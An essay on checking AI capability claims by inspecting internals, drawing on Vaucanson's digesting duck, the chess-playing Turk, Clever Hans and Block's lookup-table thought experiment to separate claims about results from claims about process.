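# Checking AI capability claims by looking inside: the precedent of Robert-Houdin and the digesting duck

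## The digesting duck and what Robert-Houdin found inside it

A capability claim is a statement that a system can produce a certain result, or that it does so by a stated process. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make such claims with every new product, such as that it translates contracts, finds tumours on scans or works through a mathematical problem step by step. Buyers, regulators and other researchers mostly check these claims with behavioural tests, which use only the system's inputs and outputs. The other way is to inspect the system's internals, the parts or computations that produce an output.

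Inspection takes more skill than testing and usually needs the owner's consent, so it is useful to know when it exposes a false claim that testing would miss. An early case is the mechanical duck that the French engineer Jacques Vaucanson announced in 1738, which he said swallowed grain, digested it and passed droppings. In the 1840s the conjurer Jean-Eugène Robert-Houdin repaired a duck that its exhibitor showed as Vaucanson's, and he later reported that the droppings were dyed breadcrumb. The episode is weaker evidence for inspection than this summary suggests, because another observer had reached much the same conclusion some sixty years earlier, other people had rebuilt the machine before Robert-Houdin received it, and his memoirs contain a good deal that is untrue.

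### What Vaucanson claimed, and what he let people see

The duck joined a mechanical flute-player that had already made Vaucanson famous. According to *The defecating duck of Jacques Vaucanson* (2014), an article on a history blog, the duck went on show in Paris in the winter of 1738, in a rented hall where visitors paid three livres each, a substantial price. Businessmen from Lyon bought the duck and its companion automata in 1742 and showed them four times a day at the Haymarket in London. They also sold Vaucanson's own description, translated into English by John Desaguliers, chaplain to the Prince of Wales.

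That description contains the claim, and Weird Historian's *The Greatest Robot of the 1700s was a Pooping Duck* reprints a long passage from it. In the passage, the duck stretches out its neck, takes corn from a hand and gulps it down with the quickened throat movements of a greedy bird, all "copied from Nature". In the stomach the food "is digested as in real Animals, by Dissolution, not Trituration". Trituration means grinding, and Vaucanson was taking a side in a dispute among natural philosophers over whether stomachs grind food or dissolve it. Pipes then carry the digested matter to the rear, where a sphincter lets it out.

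Vaucanson claimed only to imitate three steps of digestion: swallowing the grain; soaking, cooking or dissolving it; and letting it out in a visibly changed state. He did not claim a perfect digestion that could make blood and nourishing juices to keep the animal alive. This qualification gave up very little, since few visitors can have supposed that a copper bird made blood, and he still claimed all three of the steps that people had paid to see. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert repeated the qualification in the *Encyclopédie* in 1751, and *Eine höchst vollkommene Maschine* (Drux, 2017), a study of the duck's place in German literature, quotes his article.

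Even the title pages differ on how much Vaucanson claimed. The French original, *Le mécanisme du fluteur automate*, describes the duck on its title page as "digerant" (digesting). The London translation, *An account of the mechanism of an automaton*, describes it there as "macerating the food", or softening it by soaking, which is a far smaller feat. But the text of the London booklet still includes the full claim that the duck dissolves its food.

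He also left the works uncovered. *The Popular Appeal of Automata*, a web essay, quotes his explanation. He supposed that some ladies would have preferred the duck in feathers, but people had asked him to make everything visible, and he did not wish to "impose upon the Spectators by any conceal'd or juggling Contrivance". ("Juggling" then meant conjuring.) The visible works were part of the evidence for his claim. Visitors could see levers and a moving neck, and they had the inventor's word that nothing was hidden. D'Alembert found this persuasive. As Drux notes, he stressed that the whole mechanism was open to view, yet he had almost nothing to report about the stomach and fell back on the idea of a small chemical laboratory somewhere inside.

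The duck's body was a shell of pierced, gilded copper, and *The defecating duck of Jacques Vaucanson* describes a large pedestal underneath that hid the drive: a falling weight, two cylinders and some thirty levers. Vaucanson's remark about hiding nothing comes from a passage on the wings, which he was so proud of that he invited anatomists to find fault with them. He was much less forthcoming about digestion, the one process that anybody had reason to doubt, though he had put nearly everything else on display. Straight after asserting that the food dissolved, he added that this was something "I shall treat of, and shew, upon another Occasion".

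The duck also gained prestige from the Academy of Sciences, though only indirectly. The certificate that the Academy's secretary, Fontenelle, signed in May 1738 concerns the flute-player, not the duck.

### Robert-Houdin's repair

Robert-Houdin trained as a watchmaker and built automata before he became the best-known stage magician in France. In his memoirs, published in the late 1850s, he recalls searching libraries for reliable information on automata, finding Vaucanson's text of 1738, and believing it. When an exhibitor showed the duck in a room at the Palais Royal in Paris in 1844, Robert-Houdin was among the first to see it. He admired the construction and, by his own account, suspected nothing, although few people can have been better placed to detect a trick. Some time later, one of the duck's wings was damaged, and the exhibitor sent it to him for repair.

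When Robert-Houdin had the duck in his workshop, he found two unconnected mechanisms. As the duck dabbled in a vessel of seed steeped in water, its bill crushed the seed so that it slipped more easily into a pipe beneath the lower bill. The pipe carried the seed and water to a box under the stomach, where they stayed until somebody emptied it, every three or four days. At the tail, a forcing pump expelled breadcrumb that the exhibitor had coloured green. An attendant caught it on a silver tray and passed it round for the audience to admire.

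The duck ate seed, although some retellings have it eating the green breadcrumb. The exhibitor loaded the breadcrumb into the tail end before the show. In the duck that Robert-Houdin describes, nothing that entered at the bill ever came out at the tail. This matters because a generous critic might have called a duck that moved its food from one end to the other a crude model of a gut.

Whoever emptied the box twice a week knew that the digestion was false, because a machine that really used up its grain would not fill with wet seed. Robert-Houdin was amused rather than scandalised. He wrote that Vaucanson, his master in mechanics, had turned out to be his master in conjuring too, and he enjoyed the pun on *canard*, which in French means both a duck and a hoax.

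### Doubts before the repair

People had been suspicious of the duck for almost a century by then. The historian Riskin (2003) reports in *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life* that a critic in 1755 dismissed it as a coffee-grinder. The critic was right to reject the claim that the duck dissolved its food, but the comparison still credited the duck with too much, because a coffee-grinder returns what is put into it and the duck did not.

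Riskin also counts the philosopher Condorcet as an unbeliever, but Condorcet's own words are milder. His eulogy of Vaucanson in the *Histoire de l'Académie Royale des Sciences* describes two ducks, in whose stomachs the grain underwent a sort of grinding before it passed into the intestines. If real digestion works differently, he writes, the fault was not Vaucanson's, because either the physicians had guessed wrong or nature used means that Vaucanson could not imitate. Condorcet therefore doubted that living ducks digest as the machine did, but he assumed that the machine did something to the grain. He also got Vaucanson's claim backwards, since Vaucanson had specifically denied that the grain was ground.

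Friedrich Nicolai, a Berlin writer and publisher, came closer to the truth than any other observer. A travelling showman called Dumoulin had pawned the automata in Nuremberg, and they had been in packing cases for twenty-eight years when Nicolai came across them in 1781. He published his account in 1783, the year after Vaucanson's death. Modern historians give two rather different versions of what he found.

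In Riskin's version, the discovery is partly observation and partly inference. The observer saw that the food stopped at the base of the mouth tube and never reached the stomach. He then reasoned that dissolving grain would take longer than the short pause between swallowing and excretion, so the droppings could not have come from the grain and someone must have loaded them beforehand.

Drux gives a more mechanical account, quoting Nicolai second-hand from a 1982 book. In the quotation, a bellows in the lower part of the body sucks the grain into the bill through a tube that runs up to the neck, while a mass prepared in advance lies ready in the rear. The passage uses the German verb form for reported speech, and Drux believes that it reports Vaucanson, who he thinks revealed the secret himself in his 1738 memoir. This is hard to accept, because the English version of Vaucanson's description,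 sold in the exhibition hall four years later, says that the food dissolves in the stomach and travels on through pipes, and because Robert-Houdin had read the memoir and was still astonished by what he found in 1844.

It is therefore uncertain how much of the inside Nicolai saw. He could have followed the grain to the base of the mouth tube by looking through the open bodywork. To know about a bellows and a loaded compartment, he had to look into the body or hear about them from someone who had, and the reported speech fits the second better. Either way, he had less access than a repairer with the machine in pieces.

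The argument from timing is good, but it shows only that what came out was not the grain the audience had just watched the duck swallow. A living duck may also excrete an earlier meal shortly after eating, and a machine that dissolved its grain over a day could have released yesterday's portion at today's show. The observation that the grain stopped in the throat rules out digestion altogether, but somebody had to see part of the mechanism to make it.

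A visitor who couldn't look inside the duck might not have caught the trick by withholding food. Drux writes that the green mash came out once enough grain had collected in the stomach. If so, an unfed duck would have produced nothing, whether or not it really digested its food. Feeding it grain dyed bright red would have been a better test, if the visitor could come back for several days and the exhibitor allowed it.

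Goethe saw the automata in 1805 in the collection of Gottfried Christoph Beireis, a physician who had acquired them after Nicolai drew attention to them. According to *The defecating duck of Jacques Vaucanson*, he found them in a wretched state, the duck a skeleton without feathers. It still gobbled its oats but no longer digested them. This would happen if eating and excreting ran on separate mechanisms and only one had broken. But a blocked pipe in a genuine digesting machine would look the same, so Goethe's remark supports Nicolai only a little. Nicolai's exposure did not spread far, and in the 1790s British reference works still repeated the claim that the duck dissolved its food.

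### Whether to believe Robert-Houdin

The most determined attack on Robert-Houdin's honesty came from Harry Houdini, a former disciple who had taken his stage name from him and could recite whole passages of his memoirs. *The Unmasking of Robert-Houdin* (Houdini, 1908) says that a hired Parisian journalist wrote the memoirs, and calls them "a clever romance". Using old posters and programmes, Houdini argues that Robert-Houdin took credit for other people's inventions. The writing and drawing figure that supposedly made Robert-Houdin's fortune closely resembled one that the Swiss watchmaking family Jaquet-Droz had built around 1770. Robert-Houdin also gave two incompatible accounts of how he paid for his theatre, saying in one that the money came from the writing figure and in the other that it came from a grateful count whose desk he had fitted with a thief-catching lock.

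The charge most relevant to the duck is that Robert-Houdin explained other performers' tricks wrongly. He wrote that in the Indian basket trick the boy slips out through a trapdoor and hides under the magician's robe. Houdini replied that the Indian performers he had seen wore short trousers, and that the boy stays in the basket, curled around its sides. Robert-Houdin thought the Davenport Brothers, American entertainers who escaped from ropes inside a cabinet, could fold their hands almost as narrow as their wrists. Houdini, who escaped from ropes for a living, had tried this for years and was sure nobody could do it.

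Robert-Houdin's history of the chess-playing Turk, a supposed automaton with a man inside, is even less reliable. He says its maker invented it to smuggle a wounded rebel out of Russia, and that it played its first game in October 1796. Sestu, in a German discussion of the two machines, dates the chess-player to 1769 and reproduces an engraving of it published in 1789. The chess writer batgirl, in *It's Magic . . .You know*, calls the whole tale fabricated. She adds that Houdini wrote his own book after some slight from Robert-Houdin's family, which is a reason to read Houdini with care as well.

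These failures do not all weaken Robert-Houdin's account of the duck equally. He learned the Turk's history from other people and admits that he never saw the machine play, and his explanations of the basket and the ropes were guesses about performances. If he told the truth, he had taken the duck apart. But the story flatters him, because it makes him the man who learned the famous secret and presents the greatest mechanic of the previous century as a fellow conjurer. He and Nicolai also cannot be treated as fully independent witnesses, since Nicolai's account had been in print for sixty years and a conjurer interested in automata could have heard of it.

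Some accounts date the repair to 1844 and others to 1845. Robert-Houdin dates the exhibition to 1844 and says only that the wing broke some time after, so either year could be right.

A more serious problem is that the mechanism Robert-Houdin opened may not have been Vaucanson's. The digestion had already failed when Goethe saw the duck. The showman Georges Dietz later rescued it from another pawnbroker and had a Swiss mechanic, Johann Bartholomé Rechsteiner, restore it before the Paris exhibition. If the duck excreted in 1844, then Rechsteiner had repaired or replaced whatever made it do so. The forcing pump, the box and even the choice of breadcrumb may have been his. This would explain why the two descriptions disagree about the parts, with a bellows and suction in Nicolai's and a dabbling bill and a pump in Robert-Houdin's. Nobody can settle the matter by examining the duck again, because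 a fire in a Kraków museum is said to have destroyed it in 1882. Experts disagree about whether some old photographs in a Paris archive show the duck.

The duck almost certainly did not digest its food, since two witnesses agree that it didn't and no device of the 1730s could have turned whole grain into droppings during a short performance. By 1781, before Rechsteiner worked on the machine, the droppings were being loaded beforehand. Vaucanson very probably built it that way, although neither witness examined it while he owned it. Only Robert-Houdin reported the green breadcrumb and the pump, and he was describing the duck as it was in the 1840s.

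### Results and processes

Vaucanson's announcement combined a true claim about a result, that the duck takes in grain and lets out something that looks like droppings, with a false claim about a process, that the duck dissolves the grain in its stomach. Condorcet had the same distinction in mind when he praised the flute-player for imitating both the effects and the means of nature. The flute-player really did blow and finger a flute, whereas the duck imitated only the effects of digestion.

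Claims about AI mix the two just as freely. "This model answers 90 per cent of the questions in a medical examination" is a result claim, and marking the papers is the right way to check it. "This model reasons from the symptoms to the diagnosis" is a process claim. The marks alone can't confirm it, because a model could also score 90 per cent by recalling the same questions from its training material or by picking up on patterns in the wrong options.

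The process matters even when the results are good, mainly because a claim about process implies many claims about results that nobody has tested. A duck that really dissolved grain would cope with barley as well as oats, and would go on producing droppings for as long as someone fed it. The loaded duck stopped when the breadcrumb ran out. Similarly, a model that reasons about symptoms should be able to manage a patient unlike any in the textbooks, while a model that recalls examination questions may fail with the first such patient. Sometimes the customer is also paying for the process. A firm that buys automatic transcription of confidential meetings has reason to complain if it learns that clerks abroad do the typing, even if the transcripts are accurate.

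A false claim about process therefore usually implies false results somewhere. A tester could find them from outside, but it is hard to know where to look. Feeding the duck red grain is an obvious test only to someone who already suspects that the droppings aren't made from the grain.

### Where to look in an AI system

The duck had only one place to look inside, a copper body on a box, but an AI product has at least three, and inspecting them takes different skills and permissions.

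Customers rarely use an AI model alone. They use a program that passes their requests to the model and may also run a web search or a calculator, try several times and keep the best attempt, or hand difficult cases to a person. A claim that "the AI" did something can be false because the surrounding software or a person did it. An investigator can find this out by interviewing staff and reading the program's code, without a theory of how the model works, just as whoever emptied the duck's box knew the secret without understanding the mechanism.

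Investigators can also examine the system's records. Logs list what went into the system, what came out, when, and which other programs ran in between. The training data, the text and images from which the developers made the model, may contain questions from a later test, a fault called contamination. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like an account of the process, but researchers have had to run experiments to find out how closely it matches the computation behind the answer.

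The last of the three places to look is the model itself, which consists of numbers. It is the most like the inside of the duck and the hardest to read.

### Weights and activations

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. In a chatbot, the first list represents the text so far, and the second gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The software picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

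Small units do the arithmetic. They sit in layers, often with thousands of units to a layer, and the results of one layer feed the next. A simple unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The unit multiplies each input by its own number, adds the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Suppose the numbers w₁ and w₂ are 0.5 and −1, and the constant b is 4. Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1 − 3 + 4, which is 2. Inputs of 2 and 6 give 1 − 6 + 4, which is −1, so the unit outputs 0.

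The values 0.5, −1 and 4 are weights, which the network learns in training and which then stay the same for every user and every question. The outputs 2 and 0 are activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output, and they vary with the input. The weights are like the shapes and positions of the duck's parts, and the activations are like the movements of those parts during one meal.

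Nobody chooses the weights by hand or decides what each one is for. Engineers start with random weights, run the network on a piece of text and compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word. The training program then uses calculus to work out, for each weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have improved the prediction, and shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. It repeats this over trillions of words.

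Vaucanson, by contrast, knew the purpose of every part before it was made. Condorcet relates that he planned the flute-player in bed during a long illness, so exactly that separate workmen could make the parts from his drawings and the finished machine played without correction. Even so, Condorcet thought clockwork hard to interpret, and remarked that to understand a machine one has to guess how it works. Robert-Houdin could guess well because he had built pumps and pipes himself and could recognize them.

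There is much less to recognise in a neural network than in a clockwork machine. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, none of them labelled. A gear acts only on the parts it touches, but each unit in a layer may feed every unit in the next, so two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each can have a million connections between them. A single unit often responds to several apparently unrelated things, and a single skill usually depends on many units. The repairer's usual method of removing one part and seeing what stops can therefore mislead, because removing a unit may disrupt several unrelated skills, or may leave a skill working even though the unit contributes to it.

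A unit's position within its layer doesn't show what it does either, whereas the pipe's position under the duck's bill was a clue to its purpose. In a simple layered network, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output exactly the same. A layer of 1,000 units can be arranged in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × ... × 1 ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and the network behaves identically in all of them.

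Someone inspecting a neural network has one advantage over Robert-Houdin. Anyone with the weights can copy the model without damaging it, run the same input a thousand times and read every activation exactly. They can also change one number partway through a computation and see whether the answer changes.

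## Other exhibited machines and animals, and how each was tested

Robert-Houdin examined the duck in his own workshop, but most people who doubted an exhibited marvel could see or try only what its owner allowed. Three other exhibits show how much those limits mattered. Vaucanson's flute-player was genuine. A chess-playing automaton was a fake, although its exhibitor opened it before every game. A horse that seemed to do arithmetic convinced honest experts until a psychologist changed the conditions of the test.

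### The flute-player

For centuries craftsmen had built mechanical "musicians" that were music boxes with a moving figure attached, according to Linda Hall Library's *Jacques de Vaucanson*. So a visitor in 1738 who saw a wooden man hold a flute and heard a tune had good reason to suspect that the sound came from somewhere else. Vaucanson claimed that his figure really blew and fingered the instrument.

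A flautist blows a thin stream of air across a hole near one end of the tube. The stream strikes the far edge of the hole and sets the air inside vibrating. Covering or uncovering the finger holes changes the note by changing the length of tube in which the air vibrates. Even with the same holes covered, a faster stream through a narrower gap between the lips can raise the note an octave, and a badly aimed stream produces only a hiss.

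The machine therefore had to control air, lips and fingers together. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Eighteenth-Century Robot Actually Used Breathing to Play* describes nine bellows in three sets, each set driven by a different weight to supply air at a different pressure. The three pipes from the bellows joined into a single windpipe. The lips opened, closed and moved backwards and forwards over the hole of the flute, and a metal tongue inside the mouth interrupted the air between notes. *The Popular Appeal of Automata* places a cylinder and fifteen levers in the pedestal, the right number of levers for three air supplies, four lip movements, one tongue and the seven fingers needed for the flute.

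Vaucanson explained how his flute player worked in a memoir that the Academy of Sciences heard in April 1738. Many of its members had also watched the machine play its twelve tunes. In their certificate, they praised both the mechanism and the music, and said that the machine imitated by artificial means everything a human player has to do. The printed memoir gave other mechanics specific claims to dispute. Vaucanson never gave them a similar account of the duck's stomach.

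Ordinary visitors had a simpler check. The figure played a real flute, and Riskin (2016) writes in *Frolicsome Engines* that "you could even bring it your own". The Duke of Luynes noted the same thing in January 1738, but added that the holes of the machine's usual flute were flatter than normal so that the fingers sat squarely on them. A visitor's flute may therefore have leaked a little air around the fingers.

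This is a strong behavioural test because a music box in the pedestal would make the same sound whatever flute the figure held. If the figure was really playing, the audience would hear the tone and tuning of the visitor's own flute, and would hear nothing once somebody took it away. People can notice the difference without understanding bellows, and the exhibitor can't have prepared an instrument he has never seen. Sceptics at an early nineteenth-century London show of two flute-playing figures carried out a rougher version of the test by putting their own fingers over the holes.

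Riskin names nobody who brought a flute. Swapping in a visitor's flute would have shown only where the sound was made. The pedestal was nearly a metre and a half high, so a person crouching inside could have worked the levers and played a visitor's flute as well as the usual one. To rule that out, somebody had to see the cylinder working the levers, or trust the academicians.

### The Turk and its open doors

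Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official and engineer, built the chess-playing Turk in 1769 for the Empress Maria Theresa. A wooden figure in Turkish dress sat behind a chest with a chessboard on top, and it beat most people who played against it. After Kempelen died in 1804, Johann Maelzel, a maker of mechanical musicians, bought the Turk and toured Europe and the United States with it. A human player hidden in the chest chose the moves under both owners.

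Both men also invited the audience to look inside. Robert Willis (1821), in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player*, recorded Maelzel's routine:

1. He unlocked a small cupboard at the front, crammed with machinery, then opened a door behind it and held up a candle, so that light glimmered through the wheels.
2. He took the candle away, locked that back door and pulled out a long drawer at the bottom of the chest.
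3. He opened the large cupboard at front and back, and showed by candlelight that it was nearly empty.
4. He wheeled the chest round, lifted the figure's robe and opened two small doors in its body.

Mitchell's *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857) gives the fullest account of how the operator hid inside the Turk. Mitchell's father belonged to a group of Philadelphia gentlemen who had bought the machine in 1840 and restored it to working order. The operator sat on a low seat that slid along greased rails, with his legs stretched out behind the drawer. The drawer seemed as deep as the chest, but its back moved on wheels and left more than a foot of free space behind it. While the candle shone through the small cupboard, the operator was in the large one, behind closed doors. After Maelzel locked the small back door, the operator slid across behind the machinery and shut a thin partition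 after him, so Maelzel could safely open the large cupboard. Mitchell says Maelzel showed the cupboards in the opposite order, which would have worked equally well.

The Turk's brass wheels drove nothing. The operator watched the underside of the chessboard, where a small iron disc hung below each square. Magnets in the chessmen pulled the discs up, and when the opponent lifted a piece, its disc dropped and swung. The operator copied the move onto his own board and made his reply with a pantograph, a jointed linkage that carried the movement of his hand to the Turk's arm.

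Mitchell's anecdotes about Napoleon playing the Turk are probably legend, as a chess historian who knew the family pointed out soon afterwards. The description of the machinery is more trustworthy, because the owners had reassembled the Turk piece by piece. They found no sign that it had ever worked without someone inside.

Willis had reached the main conclusion more than thirty years earlier without any such access. He was 21 and published anonymously, and *Robert Willis*, a website on his life and work, credits him as the first to show that a full-sized player could fit in the chest. He treated the display as evidence, and called the whole exhibition of the mechanism "a mere stratagem". Maelzel always opened the doors in the same order, which would not have mattered if the chest held only machinery. Maelzel also showed the wheels freely while they were still, but closed the doors before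 they were supposed to move.

Willis's best argument came from counting the turns of the winding key, which anyone in the audience could have done. The more work a machine driven by a spring or a weight does, the further its key must turn to rewind it. The Turk once made 63 moves on a single winding. At other times Maelzel wound it again after seven moves, or three, and once after none, yet the key always seemed to make the same number of turns. Willis concluded that the key was connected to nothing, except perhaps a ratchet to make the noise.

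His reconstruction was less accurate than his conclusion. He claimed the operator climbed up into the figure and watched the board through its waistcoat, but according to Pollin (1997), in *April 1836 (Notes)*, the operator never left the chest.

### Poe's right answer and wrong reasons

Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, in the winter of 1835–36 and soon published an essay on it. *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints the essay. Poe also concluded that a man was inside, but his opening argument would have led him to reject any chess machine, even a real one. He wrote that an engine like Charles Babbage's can carry out a calculation because each step follows inevitably from the one before, whereas in chess no move has to follow from the last and nobody can foresee what the opponent will do. He therefore held that only a mind could play chess, and he thought this could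 be proved mathematically. Willis had made the same assumption when he wrote that mechanism "cannot usurp and exercise the faculties of mind".

A machine can play without foreseeing its opponent's moves, contrary to Poe's assumption, if it has a procedure for choosing a reply to whatever position arises. Computers that work this way now beat every human player. When Riskin assigned the essay to engineering students, they could not see why Poe thought a machine was unable to respond.

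Poe also argued that a true machine would always win, because winning every game is no harder in principle than winning one. But real chess programs lost to strong players for decades, and Poe's reasoning would have wrongly implied that they all had human operators. He was right that a person was hidden inside the Turk, but that is little evidence that this part of his method was sound.

Some of his observations were much better. He noticed that Maelzel's assistant Schlumberger, who had no obvious job beyond packing and unpacking the automata, was never visible while the Turk played. When Schlumberger fell ill on an earlier visit to Richmond, the performances stopped until he recovered, though a clockwork chess-player would not have needed him.

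Other observations by Poe are doubtful. He reports that if an opponent took back a move just as the Turk's shoulder began to stir, the arm stayed still, even when Maelzel had his back turned. He inferred that the hidden man was watching the opponent's board. But the opponent sat at a separate table, and the operator could follow only the pieces on the Turk's own board, so it is hard to see how he could have reacted to the withdrawn move. Poe also ruled out magnets, because Maelzel let spectators leave a powerful lodestone on the chest. That is a reasonable objection to an arm driven by magnets, but the operator used magnets only to read the board.

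The secret had already leaked by then. In May 1827 two boys in Baltimore saw Schlumberger climb out of the chest after a performance, and a local newspaper printed their story. In 1834 a former operator called Mouret sold his account to a Paris magazine, according to Cornhill Magazine's *The Automaton Chess-Player*. Pollin judges Poe's argument "almost entirely second-hand", with much of it taken from the physicist David Brewster, who had relied on Willis.

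Robert-Houdin's legend of the Turk, which features a wounded rebel and wrongly dates the first game to 1796, contains another error. He writes that he saw the Turk in 1844 at a mechanic's house in Belleville, near Paris. By Mitchell's account, it was then in Philadelphia, where it stayed until a fire destroyed it in 1854, so Robert-Houdin saw either a copy or nothing. This error is more damaging than the wrong date because he claimed to have seen the machine himself, and he did so in the same chapter in which he describes repairing the duck.

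### Clever Hans

In Berlin in 1904, a retired schoolmaster named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Hans, that answered questions by tapping its hoof. Hans appeared to read, add, recognise musical notes and know the calendar. *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, in Horse Journals, reports that a commission of thirteen experts under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. Von Osten was honest, but this did not show that the horse could add.

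Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1907) describes the experiments that settled whether the horse could read numbers and add. Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. To test reading, he showed Hans number cards that nobody present could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. They then repeated each sum with the answer known.

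| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 8% of 49 trials | 98% of 42 trials |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

In one series von Osten asked the questions himself. Hans tapped 14 times for a card showing an 8 that von Osten hadn't seen, and 8 times once von Osten knew the number. The two kinds of trial alternated, so tiredness or stubbornness couldn't explain the horse's failures.

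Pfungst next looked for the source of the help. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 6 per cent of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89 per cent of the 56 in which he could. (Horse Journals gives these two figures as the results of varying whether the questioner knew the answer.) An earlier test with smaller blinders had been far less clear, because in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round them. He was right in 72 per cent of those 39. Anyone who assumed, as von Osten did, that Hans had not seen the questioner in those trials would have found him right about half the time without seeing the questioner.

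Pfungst found the signal by watching the questioners. They leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, which started Hans tapping, and when he reached the right number they involuntarily jerked their heads very slightly, which stopped him. Pfungst then made these movements deliberately to control the answers. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, Hans answered 20, and when he asked for 3 plus 4 but didn't move until the 14th tap, Hans answered 14.

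Von Osten had run tests to prove that Hans heard questions he spoke only inwardly. When he blocked the sound, with lined ear-muffs for example, 19 of 20 answers were wrong. When he left a path for the sound, all 28 were right. The results fitted his theory, but Pfungst could not reproduce them, and found that Hans answered just as well when nobody put the question at all. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Von Osten expected the horse to fail when it couldn't hear him, and his own movements presumably made it fail.

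Nobody had to open the horse. A dissection would hardly have helped, since the person asking the question was doing the arithmetic.

### Who set the terms

Pfungst learned more by testing the horse Clever Hans from the outside than most of Maelzel's audiences learned by looking inside his chess machine. Maelzel decided which door to open and when, much as an AI developer may decide which parts of a system outsiders can examine. Pfungst controlled what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Von Osten, the horse's owner, kept interrupting but mostly let him do this.

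A test like Pfungst's number cards would not have worked on the Turk, however. Hans failed without his signal because he could not read or add, but the Turk's chess was real, and a harder chess problem would have shown only that something in the chest played well. A sceptic needed to test for a hidden man instead, by asking Schlumberger to sit in the front row during a game, or by asking Maelzel to open the large cupboard while the candle was still shining through the small one. Neither request required any knowledge of machinery, but Maelzel could refuse both. According to Poe, when people asked Maelzel whether the Turk was a pure machine, he always replied that he would say nothing about it. Poe took this silence as evidence that it was not, since Maelzel made his living from people believing it was and had every reason to say yes.

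## When testing from outside is enough, in theory

Maelzel's audiences could test only what Maelzel allowed. Suppose a sceptic may ask a machine anything, for as long as they like, but may never open it. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether a fake could go undetected under such questioning. Their arguments help to separate the claims that an outsider can settle from those that require looking inside the machine.

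### A machine that looks up its replies

The usual setting is the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that would pass an hour-long version of this test without any intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second speaker's replies make sense. To give the machine a personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would have given. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further message, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

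Block thought that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can answer sensibly whatever anyone types. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand. Block concluded that intelligence can't simply be the capacity to answer sensibly, and that it depends partly on how a system produces its answers. This makes "this machine is intelligent" a process claim.

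In his view, Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent. He claimed only that some processes rule out intelligence. An inspector can therefore sometimes reject a claim without knowing how the real thing works. Robert-Houdin, for example, could reject the claim that the duck digested its food without knowing how living ducks digest.

Some philosophers reject the comparison with a toaster. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines a program that models a human mind, and a second program that works out in advance every reply the first would ever give. The resulting table is just a faster version of the original, so anyone who credits the original with thought has some reason to credit the table too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic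 behaviour shows this, not its internal processes. Both disputes depend on what "intelligence" means. The narrower claim that Block's machine works out its replies during the conversation is false on any definition, and the judge could not discover this from the replies.

### Too big to build

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible messages 100 tokens long is

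50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no machine could store a reply to each message, even at one atom per reply.

Most of those messages are gibberish, and a table could give all of them the same puzzled reply. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, counts only plausible messages. He uses an estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word, so each extra word multiplies the number of plausible texts by about 32. At that rate, 100 tokens, or some 75 words, allow about 10¹¹³ plausible messages, still far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shieber then estimates very generously how much information the whole universe could hold, and finds that no table could cover about 140 words of free questioning, which is less than a minute of speech. If his estimate of the universe's capacity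 were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, 800 words would still be enough to rule out a table.

Block anticipated this objection and estimated the number of hour-long conversations at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replied that his machine only had to be conceivable, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, in which case the table could fit inside a head. Shieber answers that current physics limits how much information any region can hold, however finely its matter divides.

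The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the objection about size at a conference in 1978. He proposed amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, meaning a search or store that multiplies in size with every step. Block replied that this conceded his point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the machine.

Block was right about the definition, but Dennett's condition is more useful for checking a real machine. As Shieber argues, no real machine can physically have an exponentially large store. A long enough conversation on subjects the judge chooses can therefore show, without a look inside, that the machine is not Block's. Behavioural tests can rule out a mechanism that would need more storage than could physically exist.

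### Smaller stores and hidden helpers

Unfortunately, this rules out only a table with a reply to everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* notes that there may be other, physically possible ways of merely simulating intelligence. Block himself suggested one that combines some stored conversations with the tricks of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for keywords, so any sentence containing "father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

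McDermott doubts that tricks would help much. Even when he restricts the judge to common words and short messages, he counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. He argues that to do without most of a table of replies to those inputs, a program would need real solutions to hard problems in AI. His argument is good as long as the judge can ask about anything.

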